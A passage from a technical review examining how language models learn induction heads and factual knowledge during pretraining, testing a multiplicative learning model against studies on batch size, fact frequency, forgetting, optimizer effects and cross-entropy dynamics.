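Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the law's accuracy. Both counts contain the product B × C, which varies by a factor of about 4,000 among the 35 models, so even a rule that gave every model the same number of steps would produce a strong correlation in tokens. Predicting steps for models left out of the fit is a better test. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the regression to 28 models and predicted the other seven, R² was between 0.77 and 0.93, depending on which seven they left out. These predictions are still good, although the six Pythia models share one setting, so including some of them in the fit makes the others easier to predict.

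The regression also assumes a power law. The team ran six settings with three random seeds each, and these runs give some idea of whether that assumption holds. The observed values below are converted from the average logarithms the team reports.

| Batch size | Context size | Steps observed | Steps from the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 |
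| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 |

Both effects weaken at larger sizes. Going from a context of 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of steps by only 11%, while the formula predicts 35%. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 reduced it by 16%, while the formula predicts 40%. The formula is right to within a factor of 1.6 over the whole range, but it fits a straight line to a relationship that flattens. If the reductions continued at the slower rates from the last row, Pythia's heads would emerge near step 660 instead of 390. Xu's ratio of 3.9 at step 512 doesn't rule that out.

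Aoyama and colleagues connect the diminishing effect of batch size to a known limit. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient, but once the estimate is good, more examples add little. Noise affects timing under Adam because Adam divides each step by a measure of gradient size, which noise increases. Less noise therefore means more progress per step.

Longer contexts may delay emergence once they pass a certain length. In Muşat and colleagues' simplified task, training time grew with the square of the context length, whereas the law predicts fewer steps for longer contexts. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, also found later emergence with longer sequences. In both studies, a longer context mainly means more tokens to search for the relevant one. In ordinary text, it also means more predictions per step and more repeated phrases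 to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that these benefits run out while the search keeps getting harder, and induction heads did emerge later in some of their runs with very long contexts. If they are right, the law would apply only up to moderate context sizes.

The formula also has no term for the learning rate. The team trained all its models at the same peak rate, so the constant 574,000 includes its effect. A lower rate should delay emergence under almost any theory, so anyone using a different rate would have to measure the constant again.

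Xu's results for OLMo 1B may be an exception. The model processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, as Pythia does, so the law predicts emergence at 0.7 to 0.8 billion tokens for a context of 2,048 to 4,096. Xu found three strong induction heads in OLMo 1B only at 23 billion tokens, compared with about 6 billion for Pythia 1B. But OLMo 1B never had more than three, so 23 billion tokens is when its last strong head appeared rather than when the rise began. Xu also reports the first strong head at 2 billion tokens in one table but at about 10 billion in the text. There are no earlier checkpoints, so the OLMo results can't show whether the model is an exception.

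### Model size

When Aoyama and colleagues added model size to the regression, the exponent for size was −0.003, indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that size makes no difference in the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The 95% interval runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so a tenfold larger model could need from 26% fewer to 33% more steps. Above 350 million parameters, all the evidence comes from Pythia, which has wide gaps between its early checkpoints. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt likewise saw induction heads appear at around step 1,000 in all seven Pythia models they examined, but used only eight checkpoints per model.

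The models with 50 million to 350 million parameters, which had the same learning rate and data, support the size prediction. They are a cleaner test than Pythia, whose largest models have a peak learning rate about one-eighth that of its smallest. The rise happens during warm-up, when a skill that would need eight times as many steps at a constant learning rate needs only about 2.8 times as many. If the rise still starts at the same step in Pythia's large and small models, the large ones must be making more progress for the same learning rate.

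Denser checkpoints do show a difference among small models. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained four sizes of Pythia and chose a window of training for each that covered the rise of one induction head's score to between 0.4 and 0.5. The window ended at about step 2,000 for the model with 14 million parameters, 1,200 for 31 million, 1,000 for 70 million and 800 for 160 million. Most of that difference lies below 50 million parameters, where Aoyama and colleagues' range begins. The difference is also in when the rise ended, so larger models could start at the same time and finish sooner.

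### Start and steepness come apart

In the multiplicative model, a skill that is twice as common starts to rise in half the time and rises twice as steeply. For an induction head, the relevant frequency is how often a pair of tokens repeats in the text, because copying improves the model's prediction at each repeat.

Aoyama and colleagues selected passages to vary the share that contained at least one repeated pair, while keeping batch and context size fixed. The table gives rank correlations between each change and the two features of the curve, measured in steps.

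| Change | Correlation with start | Correlation with steepness | Multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batch | −1.0 (earlier) | 0.29 (not significant) | No change in either |
| Longer context | −1.0 (earlier) | 1.0 (steeper) | Changes both if repeats become more common |
| More repeated pairs | −0.64 (not significant) | 0.93 (steeper) | Changes both in proportion |

More repetition made the rise steeper but didn't significantly change when it started. Batch size mainly changed when the rise started, with little effect on its steepness, so no single rate could produce both patterns.

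The lack of an effect on the start is less certain than the table suggests. The reported p-value of 0.12 implies only seven runs. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be significant, and the observed one is in the predicted direction. The frequency of repetitive passages also varied little. A run with 30% repetitive passages formed no induction head, so the seven runs presumably span 30% to 100%, a factor of at most 3.3. Still, a proportional effect would have moved the start by up to that factor, while repeated runs at a context of 64 tokens differed by only about 15%, so the correlation should have been almost perfect. The seven runs are therefore good evidence against a proportional shift but weak evidence against any shift at all.

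The steepness result is also hard to interpret, because runs with more repetition reached higher final scores, and a curve that climbs higher in the same time is steeper even if its rate r is unchanged. Dividing each slope by the curve's total rise would separate the effect of r from the effect of the higher final score. If the different final scores reflect different final strengths, the multiplicative model can't account for them, because in that model a skill's frequency never changes its target.

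Zucchet and colleagues found a much larger effect of repetition on timing. In their small transformer, showing the relevant token twice as often within a sequence shortened the initial plateau by about 43%. But they measured the time until the loss fell below a threshold, and a faster drop gets there sooner even if it starts at the same time. Their task also differs from language modeling, so both results can be right.

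The start may be fixed because an induction head has to wait for its previous-token head. Attending to the previous token helps predict ordinary text whether or not any pair repeats, so extra repetition might not make that first step happen much earlier and would speed up only what comes after. The windows that Chen and colleagues chose fit this account. At all four sizes, the window for the previous-token head ended before the one for the induction head. Olsson and colleagues also built the first step into the attention calculation by hand, and the mechanism could then form within a single layer. If the wait is real, the independence prediction fails for a pair of skills whose connection researchers understand in detail.

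### Repetition that doesn't pay

A count of repeated pairs is too crude a measure of frequency. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled two quantities separately. Frequency, as they define it, is how often a token reappears in the same passage. Reliability is how often the reappearing token is followed by the same token as before. In "A B C A B", the second A gives the model an opportunity to copy the token that followed the first A, and copying correctly predicts B.

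They trained 60 models on different combinations. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, the model formed an induction head. With the values swapped, it didn't, although repeated pairs made up 9% of the tokens in both cases. By their fitted formula, the final score reaches one half when

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If half the tokens are reappearances, the reliability has to be about 20%. If only 1% are, it has to be about 89%.

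The multiplicative model could treat reliability as part of the target scale S, since copying should be only as strong as it is useful. The two swapped settings would then have the same rate but different final strengths. A sharp boundary is harder to explain, because in the model even a rare skill eventually takes off. Some of the runs without induction heads may have ended too early.

The boundary doesn't hold for ordinary text. At a context of 64 tokens, the team's web text has an average frequency of 17% and a reliability of only 7%, far below what the formula requires, yet models trained on it at that context size still formed induction heads. Repetition in real text is uneven. For example, a surname reliably follows the same first name, while the word after "the" keeps changing. A model can learn from the reliable cases even when the average is low.

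Chen and colleagues tested the role of such cases in Pythia's own training data. They estimated how much each training example had contributed to an induction head, then retrained the models with the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, either removed or repeated. Removing these examples delayed the head and repeating them sped it up, while removing or repeating random examples had almost no effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as markup code and strings of meaningless characters. The models ended with similar scores after every change, so here repetition changed the speed of learning but not its final level, as the multiplicative model requires. At three of the four model sizes, removal began at the first training step, so the delay there could come from a later start, a slower rise or both.

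## Facts: how frequency sets the time of learning, and forgetting

Practice on a fact is easier to count than practice for an induction head. The fact that Paris is the capital of France has a subject (France), a relation (having as its capital) and an object (Paris), and a program can count the passages in open training data that mention both France and Paris. Facts also vary widely in frequency, with some appearing in a handful of documents and others in many thousands.

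In the logistic equation, a fact's frequency p and the training time t appear only as a product, which is proportional to the number of times the fact has appeared in training so far. If learning time is proportional to 1/p, as predicted, every fact needs the same number of appearances. At a constant learning rate, the model should learn a fact that appears 50 times in 10,000 steps as well as one that appears 50 times in 100,000 steps.

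### Counting a fact

The simplest method is to match strings. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, counted the documents in OLMo's training data that contain the names of both the fact's subject and its object. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, required both names in the same sentence but also accepted alternative names. Neither method checks that the passage states the fact, so a sentence about a strike that spread from Paris to the rest of France would count as an occurrence of the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

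String matching also misses passages that use other words for an entity and picks up passages about something else. A search for "Buffalo Bills", the American football team, misses passages that only say "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds passages about the city or the animal. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) instead labeled the mentions of people, places and other entities throughout English Wikipedia, using its hyperlinks, a program that identifies names from their context, and another that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. The team behind it then trained 12 models on this text, so they can look up which training steps mentioned an entity. At least 97% of the passages they retrieved were correct, however many they retrieved per entity. With string matching, that share fell to 84% for exact names, and to 27% when they ignored capital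 letters and added alternative names.

Errors in counting how often facts occur can change the measured slope of log learning time against log frequency. Suppose one fact occurs 100 times and another 10,000 times, and the model takes 100 times as long to learn the rarer one, so the true slope is −1. The table shows the slope a researcher would measure under different counting errors.

| Error | Counts found | Measured slope |
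|---|---|---|
| Half of all mentions missed | 50 and 5,000 | −1.00 |
| 400 false matches added to each fact | 500 and 10,400 | −1.52 |
| More mentions missed for the common fact | 90 and 4,500 | −1.18 |
| False matches mostly for the common fact | 100 and 40,000 | −0.77 |

Random errors in the counts of individual facts flatten the slope. If the true counts typically vary by a factor of 10 and the errors by a factor of 3.2, a slope of −1 shrinks to −0.8. A measured slope of −0.8 would therefore not refute the frequency prediction, and a measured slope of −1 could result from errors that cancel each other out.

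### Recall against frequency in OLMo

Liu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, using checkpoints up to step 400,000 (about 1.7 trillion tokens). They compared the probability of a correct answer with the logarithm of the fact's frequency. The correlation was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000, but it was 0.95 at step 30,000 and still 0.93 at step 400,000.

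The multiplicative model predicts that recall at any one checkpoint follows an S-shaped curve against log-frequency. Each time the number of training steps doubles, the curve should shift toward rarer facts by a factor of two, so it should shift by a factor of about 13 between steps 30,000 and 400,000. Plotting the frequency at which the language model recalls half the facts at each checkpoint would directly test for this shift, which a correlation can't show.

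The English results suggest that something other than frequency keeps the model from recalling many facts. Accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000 and then barely improved, although the model's exposure to each fact grew about eightfold by step 400,000. Liu and colleagues found that a cutoff of 108 documents best separated recalled English facts from the rest at step 400,000, classifying 82% of them correctly. Labeling every fact as recalled would have been almost as accurate. Only seven of the errors were recalled facts below the cutoff. The rest were about 200 facts that the model failed to recall even though each appears in at least 108 documents.

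In languages other than English, the model often recalled facts that were rare in the language tested. For Catalan, 384 recalled facts fell below the best frequency cutoff. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are common, and find that transfer mainly helps with relations that involve names. Counting only a fact's Catalan occurrences therefore leaves out some of the text the model learned it from. The transfer also contradicts the independence prediction if the English and Catalan versions of a fact count as separate skills.

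### Recall against the number of encounters

Christoph and colleagues came closer to a test of equal encounters. They trained eight models of four architectures, with roughly 200 million to 400 million parameters, on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They saved 42 checkpoints of each model and counted how often each fact had appeared in the training data by each checkpoint. To test a fact, they had the model rank versions of a sentence such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" with different cities filled in.

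Christoph and colleagues grouped facts by number of encounters and measured each group's accuracy. They decided against recording a moment at which the model learns each fact, because a model can guess an answer from related facts, and it can answer correctly at one checkpoint and wrongly at a later one. For the rarer groups, accuracy settled fairly early in training and then changed less and less. From then on, a given number of encounters produced about the same accuracy regardless of when in training they occurred, as the frequency prediction requires. Near the start, the same number produced lower accuracy. Christoph and colleagues suggest that a model has to learn some language before it can learn facts well.

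Each group contains different facts at different points in training, though. Facts encountered ten times early in training are much more common than facts encountered only ten times by the end. If common facts are also easier to learn for other reasons, the agreement is partly a coincidence.

Accuracy also rose far more gradually than the multiplicative model predicts for facts of equal difficulty. For the final models, Christoph and colleagues fitted

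P(correct) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

where x is the number of encounters and α measures how efficiently a model learns. In the best model, α was 0.12. The formula then gives 34% accuracy after ten encounters, 49% after 100 and 62% after 1,000. It underestimates common facts, since this model got 85% right among those it had met at least 1,024 times. Even so, the rise takes a factor of hundreds, while a single multiplicative skill goes from 10% to 90% of its strength over a 2.8-fold increase in encounters. Facts with equal counts must need very different numbers of encounters, or the counts must be badly wrong.

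Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, avoided the counting problem by writing biographies of fictional people. Each appeared between 1 and 256 times, spread evenly through training. When the biographies were mixed into a billion tokens of web text, the model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. Average recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 encounters. Under the multiplicative model, a 1.9-fold increase would be enough, so facts with exactly equal counts still differ widely.

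Their main aim was to compare ordinary training with training in 4-bit arithmetic, which takes less compute but slowed learning slightly. At any moment, the gap between the two was largest for facts that the models were in the middle of learning, so the position of the largest gap shows how far learning had progressed. The table gives this position for models trained on biographies alone. The last column follows from the even spacing of the encounters.

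| Point in training | Facts with the largest gap, by total encounters | Encounters by then |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the way | 256 | about 51 |
| Halfway | 16 to 32 | 8 to 16 |
| End | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |

The models learned common facts first, but the number of encounters they needed to learn a fact fell by more than a factor of ten as training went on. The learning rate was constant for most of the run, so it can't explain the drop. In web text the number was steadier, at about 32 to 64 encounters halfway through training and 32 at the end.

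*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a similar result for whole relations, such as country and capital, in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It reconstructed the training batches to count how often subjects and objects had appeared together by each checkpoint, then tested whether a single linear transformation could turn the model's representation of a subject into the right object. Such a transformation usually existed once the average count for a relation passed some threshold, even early in training. This is consistent with learning that takes a fixed number of encounters, but averages over a relation don't show when the model learned any single fact.

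### Predicting when Pythia learns a fact

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, predicted when Pythia learns single facts. Each fact has a right answer and an alternative. A fact's acquisition time is the first training step after which the log-probability of the right answer stays above that of the alternative by a fixed margin.

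The predictions use word-sequence statistics from the training corpus. For "The capital of France is", with "Paris" as the answer and "Rome" as the alternative, these would be how much more often "Paris" appears than "Rome" overall, after "is", and after "France is". Picozzi fitted a formula on one set of facts and applied it unchanged to new ones, 180 for the two smaller models and 300 for the largest. The table gives the median error in doublings of training time, so an error of 1 means the prediction was off by a factor of two.

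| Model | Corpus statistics | Same time for every fact | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.77 | 1.04 | 2.02 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.95 | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.96 | 0.98 | 2.34 |

The formula beat both baselines at every size, but the improvement was clear only for the 160-million-parameter model. For the 410-million-parameter model, it was hardly better than predicting the same learning time for every fact. The measurements are also coarse. At most 20 checkpoints cover the about 17 doublings of the step count in Pythia's training, so neighboring checkpoints are nearly a doubling apart on average.

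These results don't test the frequency prediction, because the statistics describe how strongly the corpus favors one answer over another. That margin can be large whether the corpus states a fact ten times or ten thousand times.

A separate experiment in the paper shows that equally frequent facts can take different amounts of time to learn. Picozzi trained small transformers on artificial languages in which some answers could be predicted from simple statistics and others only from deeper evidence. In one language, the deep answers depended on the parity of four cues, much like the puzzle behind the multiplicative model. Each fact appeared equally often in the simple and deep versions, but the deep version took 1.75 to 2.86 times as many steps to learn, depending on the architecture and the language. Nam and colleagues could use one correction factor for all five of their skills because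 every skill involved three bits. Real facts would need different factors, which can't be calculated from the number of mentions alone.

Picozzi also compared how many of 300 facts Pythia 70M and 160M had acquired at each point in training. The two curves differed by a median of 2.1 facts when plotted against held-out loss, about a third of the difference when plotted against training steps. As with the OPT models, model size affected when the models reached a given stage, which counts against the size prediction. The comparison covers only two small models, and they could have acquired the same number of facts without acquiring the same ones.

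### The plateau before recall

An earlier experiment offers a likely explanation for the falling number of encounters in Lu and Zhang's biographies. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also trained small transformers on fictional biographies, with six attributes per person, such as birthplace and employer. They tested the models on sentences worded differently from those in training, so a model could not succeed by repeating a memorized sentence.

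Learning had three phases. First, the models quickly learned how common each city or employer was overall. Their loss then stayed level for a long time, at the value expected from predicting with these overall frequencies and no information about individuals. Finally, they began to connect people with their attributes.

During the plateau, the models were building the attention circuits that recall requires. To name a person's employer, a model has to attend to the person's name. Until it does, errors in the answer do little to correct how the model processes the name, so the facts are hard to store. To test this, the team trained models from scratch with attention patterns copied from a reference model. With patterns from after the plateau, the models had no plateau. With patterns from very early in training, they learned more slowly than with untrained patterns, because the early patterns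 directed attention to the words that indicate the attribute and away from the name.

The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. All people appeared equally often in this experiment, so doubling their number halved the frequency of each. The time of takeoff was therefore nearly inversely proportional to frequency.

When some people appeared more often than others, though, the plateau depended mainly on the most common ones. Once the model had built circuits on them, it could use those circuits for everyone. The plateau was shortest when a person's frequency was proportional to their rank raised to a power between −0.6 and −0.8. More skewed data made it longer again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people. Training first on a subset of the people and then on all of them also shortened the plateau, and the models had learned more by the end. In the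 multiplicative model, by contrast, making other people more common could never make a rare person's facts take off earlier.

After the plateau, the model took longer to learn facts about people who appeared less often. A rare fact's learning time is thus the wait for the shared circuits to form plus a period that depends on the fact's own frequency. If the wait is long, facts of different frequencies will have more similar learning times than 1/p predicts, and the measured slope will be flatter than −1.

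### Proportional, or only in the right order?

No study here measures a slope of −1 for single facts in ordinary text. The almost proportional plateau comes closest, but the frequencies of all facts changed together in that result, and the skewed data show that a fact's own frequency doesn't set the plateau. The steady accuracies that Christoph and colleagues report are compatible with proportionality on average, from partway through training. The OLMo correlations show only that models recall frequent facts better.

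LMEnt has the data for a direct test, with dense checkpoints and a reliable count of mentions at every step. A researcher could find the step at which each fact's log-probability passes a fixed level, then regress the logarithm of that step on the logarithm of the fact's frequency. The analysis would have to include facts that the model never learns, with their learning times recorded as later than the end of training, because dropping them would remove the slowest of the rare facts and flatten the slope.

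### Facts gained and lost

LMEnt also shows how unstable a model's knowledge of individual facts is. Gottesman and colleagues tested their 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and recorded which of the facts that had appeared in each interval it started or stopped answering correctly. Both learning and forgetting increased with frequency. The model learned 8% of the facts that appeared 1 to 10 times and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times.

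Forgetting may increase with frequency because the model knows a larger share of common facts and so has more of them to lose. Suppose it knows 70% of common facts and 10% of rare ones, and forgets one in fourteen of the facts it knows in each group. It then loses 5% of all common facts but only 0.7% of all rare ones. Dividing the number of facts forgotten by the number known at the start of the interval would show whether known common facts are really more likely to be forgotten.

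How the text refers to an entity may also matter. Among the most frequent facts, the ones that the model answered correctly had more often appeared with both names spelled out, and less often with phrases such as "the 47th president". The model can therefore get different amounts of practice on two facts with the same count, even when every mention is labeled correctly.

Total accuracy can still follow a smooth curve. Let a be the share of facts the model knows, g the share of unknown facts it gains in each interval and l the share of known facts it loses. Then

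change in a = g(1 − a) − l a

and a climbs smoothly toward g/(g + l). With g = 12% and l = 3%, it levels off at 80%. From then on, the model gains 24 of every 1,000 facts in each interval and loses 24 others, and the curve is flat. A smooth rise in accuracy is therefore no evidence that single facts stay learned.

Some of these changes probably occur when two answers have nearly equal probabilities. Gottesman and colleagues found that facts whose answers changed more often between checkpoints were easier to override with a false statement in the prompt, which suggests that the model stored them weakly.

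*Hubble* (2025) inserted chosen texts into the training data during limited periods. For Wikipedia passages inserted 256 times, the log-likelihood rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended and then declined. Accuracy on a set of inserted paraphrases followed the same course. This happened in all four runs of the experiment. The end of the insertions clearly caused the decline, and close calls can't explain it because log-likelihood is a continuous measure. In the multiplicative model, a skill that disappears from the data has a frequency of zero, so its strength should stay constant. These results concern memorized texts rather than facts in the stricter sense.

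New facts can also overwrite old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training only on biographies of new people, the models forgot much about the original people within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the damage but didn't prevent the initial drop in recall. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a simple network without attention behaved the same way, so the damage probably occurs in the feed-forward layers, where the model stores the associations. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports a similar instability in a finished 1-billion-parameter model trained on a set of documents 100 times over. The model's perplexity fell steadily, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

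Forgetting between encounters would also change the frequency prediction. Suppose each encounter adds a fixed amount to a fact's strength, and the strength decays at a rate λ per step. The strength then approaches a limit proportional to the fact's frequency p, and the model never learns a fact whose limit lies below the level needed for recall. If p₀ is the lowest frequency that suffices, the learning time is

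t = −ln(1 − p₀/p)/λ

For common facts, the learning time is close to p₀/(λp), so it is roughly proportional to 1/p. Near the minimum frequency, it grows much faster as p falls. A fact at twice the minimum frequency takes 6.6 times as long as one at ten times the minimum, though it is only five times rarer. This could help explain why facts that appeared only a few times in web text were rarely learned, whereas in the multiplicative model every skill takes off eventually.

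The monotonicity prediction fails for material that stops recurring in the training data. The evidence that it also fails for facts that keep appearing is weaker, because it comes from right-or-wrong answers in a single LMEnt model. Tracking the log-probabilities of the same facts in a second run with a different seed would show which cases of forgetting are real.

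## Which assumptions of the model fail

The multiplicative model assumes that each skill grows independently. This assumption fails when a language model can't learn facts until shared circuits have formed. The multiplicative model also assumes plain gradient descent, squared error, a constant learning rate and a separate measurement for every skill, and language models meet none of these assumptions exactly. Dropping any one of them changes the predicted curve, which can explain some departures from the six predictions but not others.

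### When one skill waits for another

Suppose skill B can grow only to the extent that the network already has skill A. Let R_A and R_B be the two strengths as fractions of their targets:

dR_A/dt = r_A R_A (1 − R_A)

dR_B/dt = r_B R_A R_B (1 − R_B)

The factor R_A in the second line is the only change from the original equation. Skill A still follows a logistic curve. For B, the logarithm of R_B/(1 − R_B) used to rise at the constant rate r_B, and now rises at r_B R_A. Adding up that rate over time gives

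ln(R_B/(1 − R_B)) = c + (r_B/r_A) ln(1 + R₀(exp(r_A t) − 1))

where R₀ is A's starting strength and c is B's starting value. Once the network has learned A, the last term is close to r_B(t − m_A), where m_A is A's midpoint. It is as if B's training had begun at A's midpoint.

Suppose A occurs in 0.5% of the examples. With the settings of the first worked example, it takes off at step 24,000 and reaches its midpoint at step 46,000. Both skills start at 1% of their targets. The table gives B's takeoff and width in steps.

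| Share of examples with B | Takeoff if independent | Takeoff if B needs A | Width if independent | Width if B needs A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,200 | 26,200 | 2,200 | 11,000 |
| 5% | 2,400 | 33,400 | 4,400 | 12,500 |
| 0.5% | 24,000 | 69,100 | 44,000 | 44,900 |

Making B 20 times as common brings its takeoff forward by a factor of only 2.6. When B occurs in 5% of the examples, halving B's frequency delays its takeoff to step 41,400, while halving A's frequency delays it to step 52,400. A common skill with a rare prerequisite therefore starts late and rises steeply. In the second row, the width is about 0.3 times the midpoint, while the independent model requires 0.96. This could explain why late tokens in the million-token study had narrow drops, and why more repetition made the rise of induction heads steeper without clearly moving its start.

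Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested for such a dependence directly in *Physics of Skill Learning*. They trained a small network on three equally frequent parity tasks. The first used bits 1 and 2, the second used bits 3 and 4, and the third used all four, so the network could get the third answer by combining the other two. It began to learn the third task just after it had mastered the others. When they replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned it much later. This comparison shows a dependence, which late learning alone would not have done, since four-bit parities are harder than two-bit ones anyway.

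The model multiplies the third skill's growth by a factor that is meant to stay small until the network has learned both parts. This factor is the product of the two parts' strengths, each raised to the power 0.01. It already equals 0.95 when both parts are at 10% of full strength, so it would hardly delay the third skill. The exponent is probably a misprint for a large number.

### Adam and the link to frequency

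In plain gradient descent, a model learns a rare skill slowly because the skill contributes little to the average gradient. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the root mean square of its recent gradients. If only one skill uses a weight, the skill's frequency affects both quantities and largely cancels in the ratio.

How much of the effect of a skill's frequency cancels depends on how often the skill occurs per batch. Suppose it occurs N times on average, with the count following a Poisson distribution. The average gradient is proportional to N and the root mean square to √(N² + N), so the step is proportional to √(N/(N + 1)). Frequency therefore makes almost no difference once a skill occurs more than a few times per batch. Even when it averages far less than one occurrence per batch, a tenfold drop in frequency slows learning only about threefold. In Pythia's batches,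 a pattern that occurs once in 200,000 tokens appears about ten times. If every skill had its own weights, most of the skills that researchers can study in Pythia would have similar learning times.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, measured the effect on real text. They trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles and divided the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. Stochastic gradient descent hardly reduced the loss on the rarest groups, while Adam reduced it in every group. The same contrast appeared in smaller models when each step used the whole dataset, so it can't be caused by rare words missing from small batches.

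Kunstner and colleagues also prove a result for a simple problem in which every class has its own input. Under gradient flow, the loss on a class of frequency p falls in proportion to 1/(pt), where t is training time. Under sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that moves each weight downhill by a fixed amount, the loss falls exponentially at a rate independent of p. They point out that this setting favors sign descent because no two classes share a weight. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) reports that, as the vocabulary grows, sign descent scales better than gradient descent if word frequency falls no faster than one over rank, but worse if it falls faster.

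Sharing weights between skills changes when each skill is learned. Liu and colleagues applied sign descent to a loss with four terms, each a tenth the size of the one before. All four terms fell together when each depended on its own weight. When each depended on a mixture of the weights, they fell one after another, because the largest remaining term determined the sign of almost every step until that term was close to zero. Neither pattern gives learning times proportional to 1/p.

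A network trained with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, took only about twice as long to learn the rarer one. In simulations with two tasks, the rarer task's learning time grew roughly as 1/p under gradient descent and leveled off at about twice that of the common task under sign descent, with Adam in between. The two-layer network that matched the 1/p rule in Nam and colleagues' test was trained with stochastic gradient descent, so that result is weak evidence about models trained with Adam.

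### The resource and domino models

Liu and colleagues explain the delay as competition for updates. In their resource model, u is the unlearned part of a skill, and

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (Σ p_j u_j + N₀)

Each skill's share of the available updates is proportional to the size of its gradient, p_i u_i, and N₀ stands for updates wasted on noise. If two skills differ in frequency by a factor of ten and no updates are wasted, the common skill reaches 90% at time 1.1/η, when the rare one is at 21%. The rare skill then gets nearly all the updates and reaches 90% at 1.9/η, which is 1.7 times as long as the common skill took, instead of ten times.

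The rare skill starts slowly and then accelerates, although the equation contains no product of parameters. A delayed rise therefore does not by itself establish multiplicative learning. Because all skills share the same denominator, the network passes through the same combinations of skills as in the single-parameter model from the first section, but at a different speed.

The domino model is the extreme case, with no waste and each skill far more common than the next. Skills then rise one at a time, in straight lines, and each takes the same time t₀, so the n-th skill is complete after n t₀, however rare it is. If frequency falls with rank as n^(−(α + 1)), learning time is proportional to p^(−1/(α + 1)). For α = 0.4, the value corresponding to the slope of −1.4 in Michaud and colleagues' clustering test, the exponent is −0.71. They measured −0.81 on 500 parity tasks with Adam, between the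 domino value and −1. If those tasks had the same α, this is roughly what partial competition should produce. When Liu and colleagues varied Adam's settings on 500 parity tasks, the exponents for total loss under the best-performing settings also tended to lie between the two theories' predictions.

The domino model's most distinctive prediction is equal widths, which resemble the shared pulse in the million-token study. But the prediction depends on the assumption that only one skill grows at a time. This assumption fails in real text, where many tokens are in the middle of their drop at once and neighboring skills in a long power law have almost the same frequency.

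### Cross-entropy and its slow tail

The logistic equation comes from squared error. Language models train on surprisal, also known as the cross-entropy loss, and convert a score for each token into probabilities with the softmax function. Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, solve a simple case with K classes and a single layer of weights. If π is a class's frequency and p is now the probability the model gives to the right class, then

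dp/dt = (K/(K − 1)) π p (1 − p)²

A logistic curve would have (1 − p) here instead of (1 − p)². The extra factor slows the last part of the rise, because training changes a score less as the answer's probability approaches 1. The table compares the two shapes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Time is given as a multiple of the midpoint, and both curves start at a probability of 1/50,000.

| Probability of the right token | Logistic curve | Cross-entropy |
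|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 1.86 |
| 99% | 1.42 | 9.7 |

The rise from 50% to 90% takes 3.3 times as long as the rise from 10% to 50%. A fit that forces the two to take equal time will get either the upper level or the rate wrong. All times in the solution are still proportional to 1/π, so the frequency and width predictions hold and only the shape prediction fails. With power-law frequencies, the total loss also keeps the same exponent, α/(α + 1), apart from a logarithmic factor.

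In this model, probability has an initial delay even without a second layer, because it starts at 1/K and grows in proportion to itself. Surprisal has no such delay, because it falls at a rate proportional to (1 − p)², which is greatest at the first step. An S-shaped probability curve is therefore weak evidence for feedback between layers. A long flat stretch in surprisal before a drop requires a cause that this model leaves out, such as feedback or a prerequisite skill.

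The long tail should mainly affect tokens that are nearly certain given their context. If the right token has a true probability of 70%, training changes its logit at a rate proportional to 0.7 − p, where p is the model's probability for that token, and p approaches 70% exponentially.

In *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) study a two-layer linear network with equally common classes and special starting weights, which let them separate its outputs into components. While the outputs are small, each component follows its own logistic equation, so the multiplicative model describes the start of learning. As the outputs grow, each component's growth starts to depend on all the others, so the independence prediction fails even though the data are balanced and noiseless. Learning also slows exponentially. Larger outputs always lower the loss a little further,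 so skill strength has no finite target S to approach.

### Steps replaced by accumulated learning rate

When the learning rate changes, its running total H(t) replaces the product of rate and time in the logistic formula:

R/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) exp(−2 S p H(t)))

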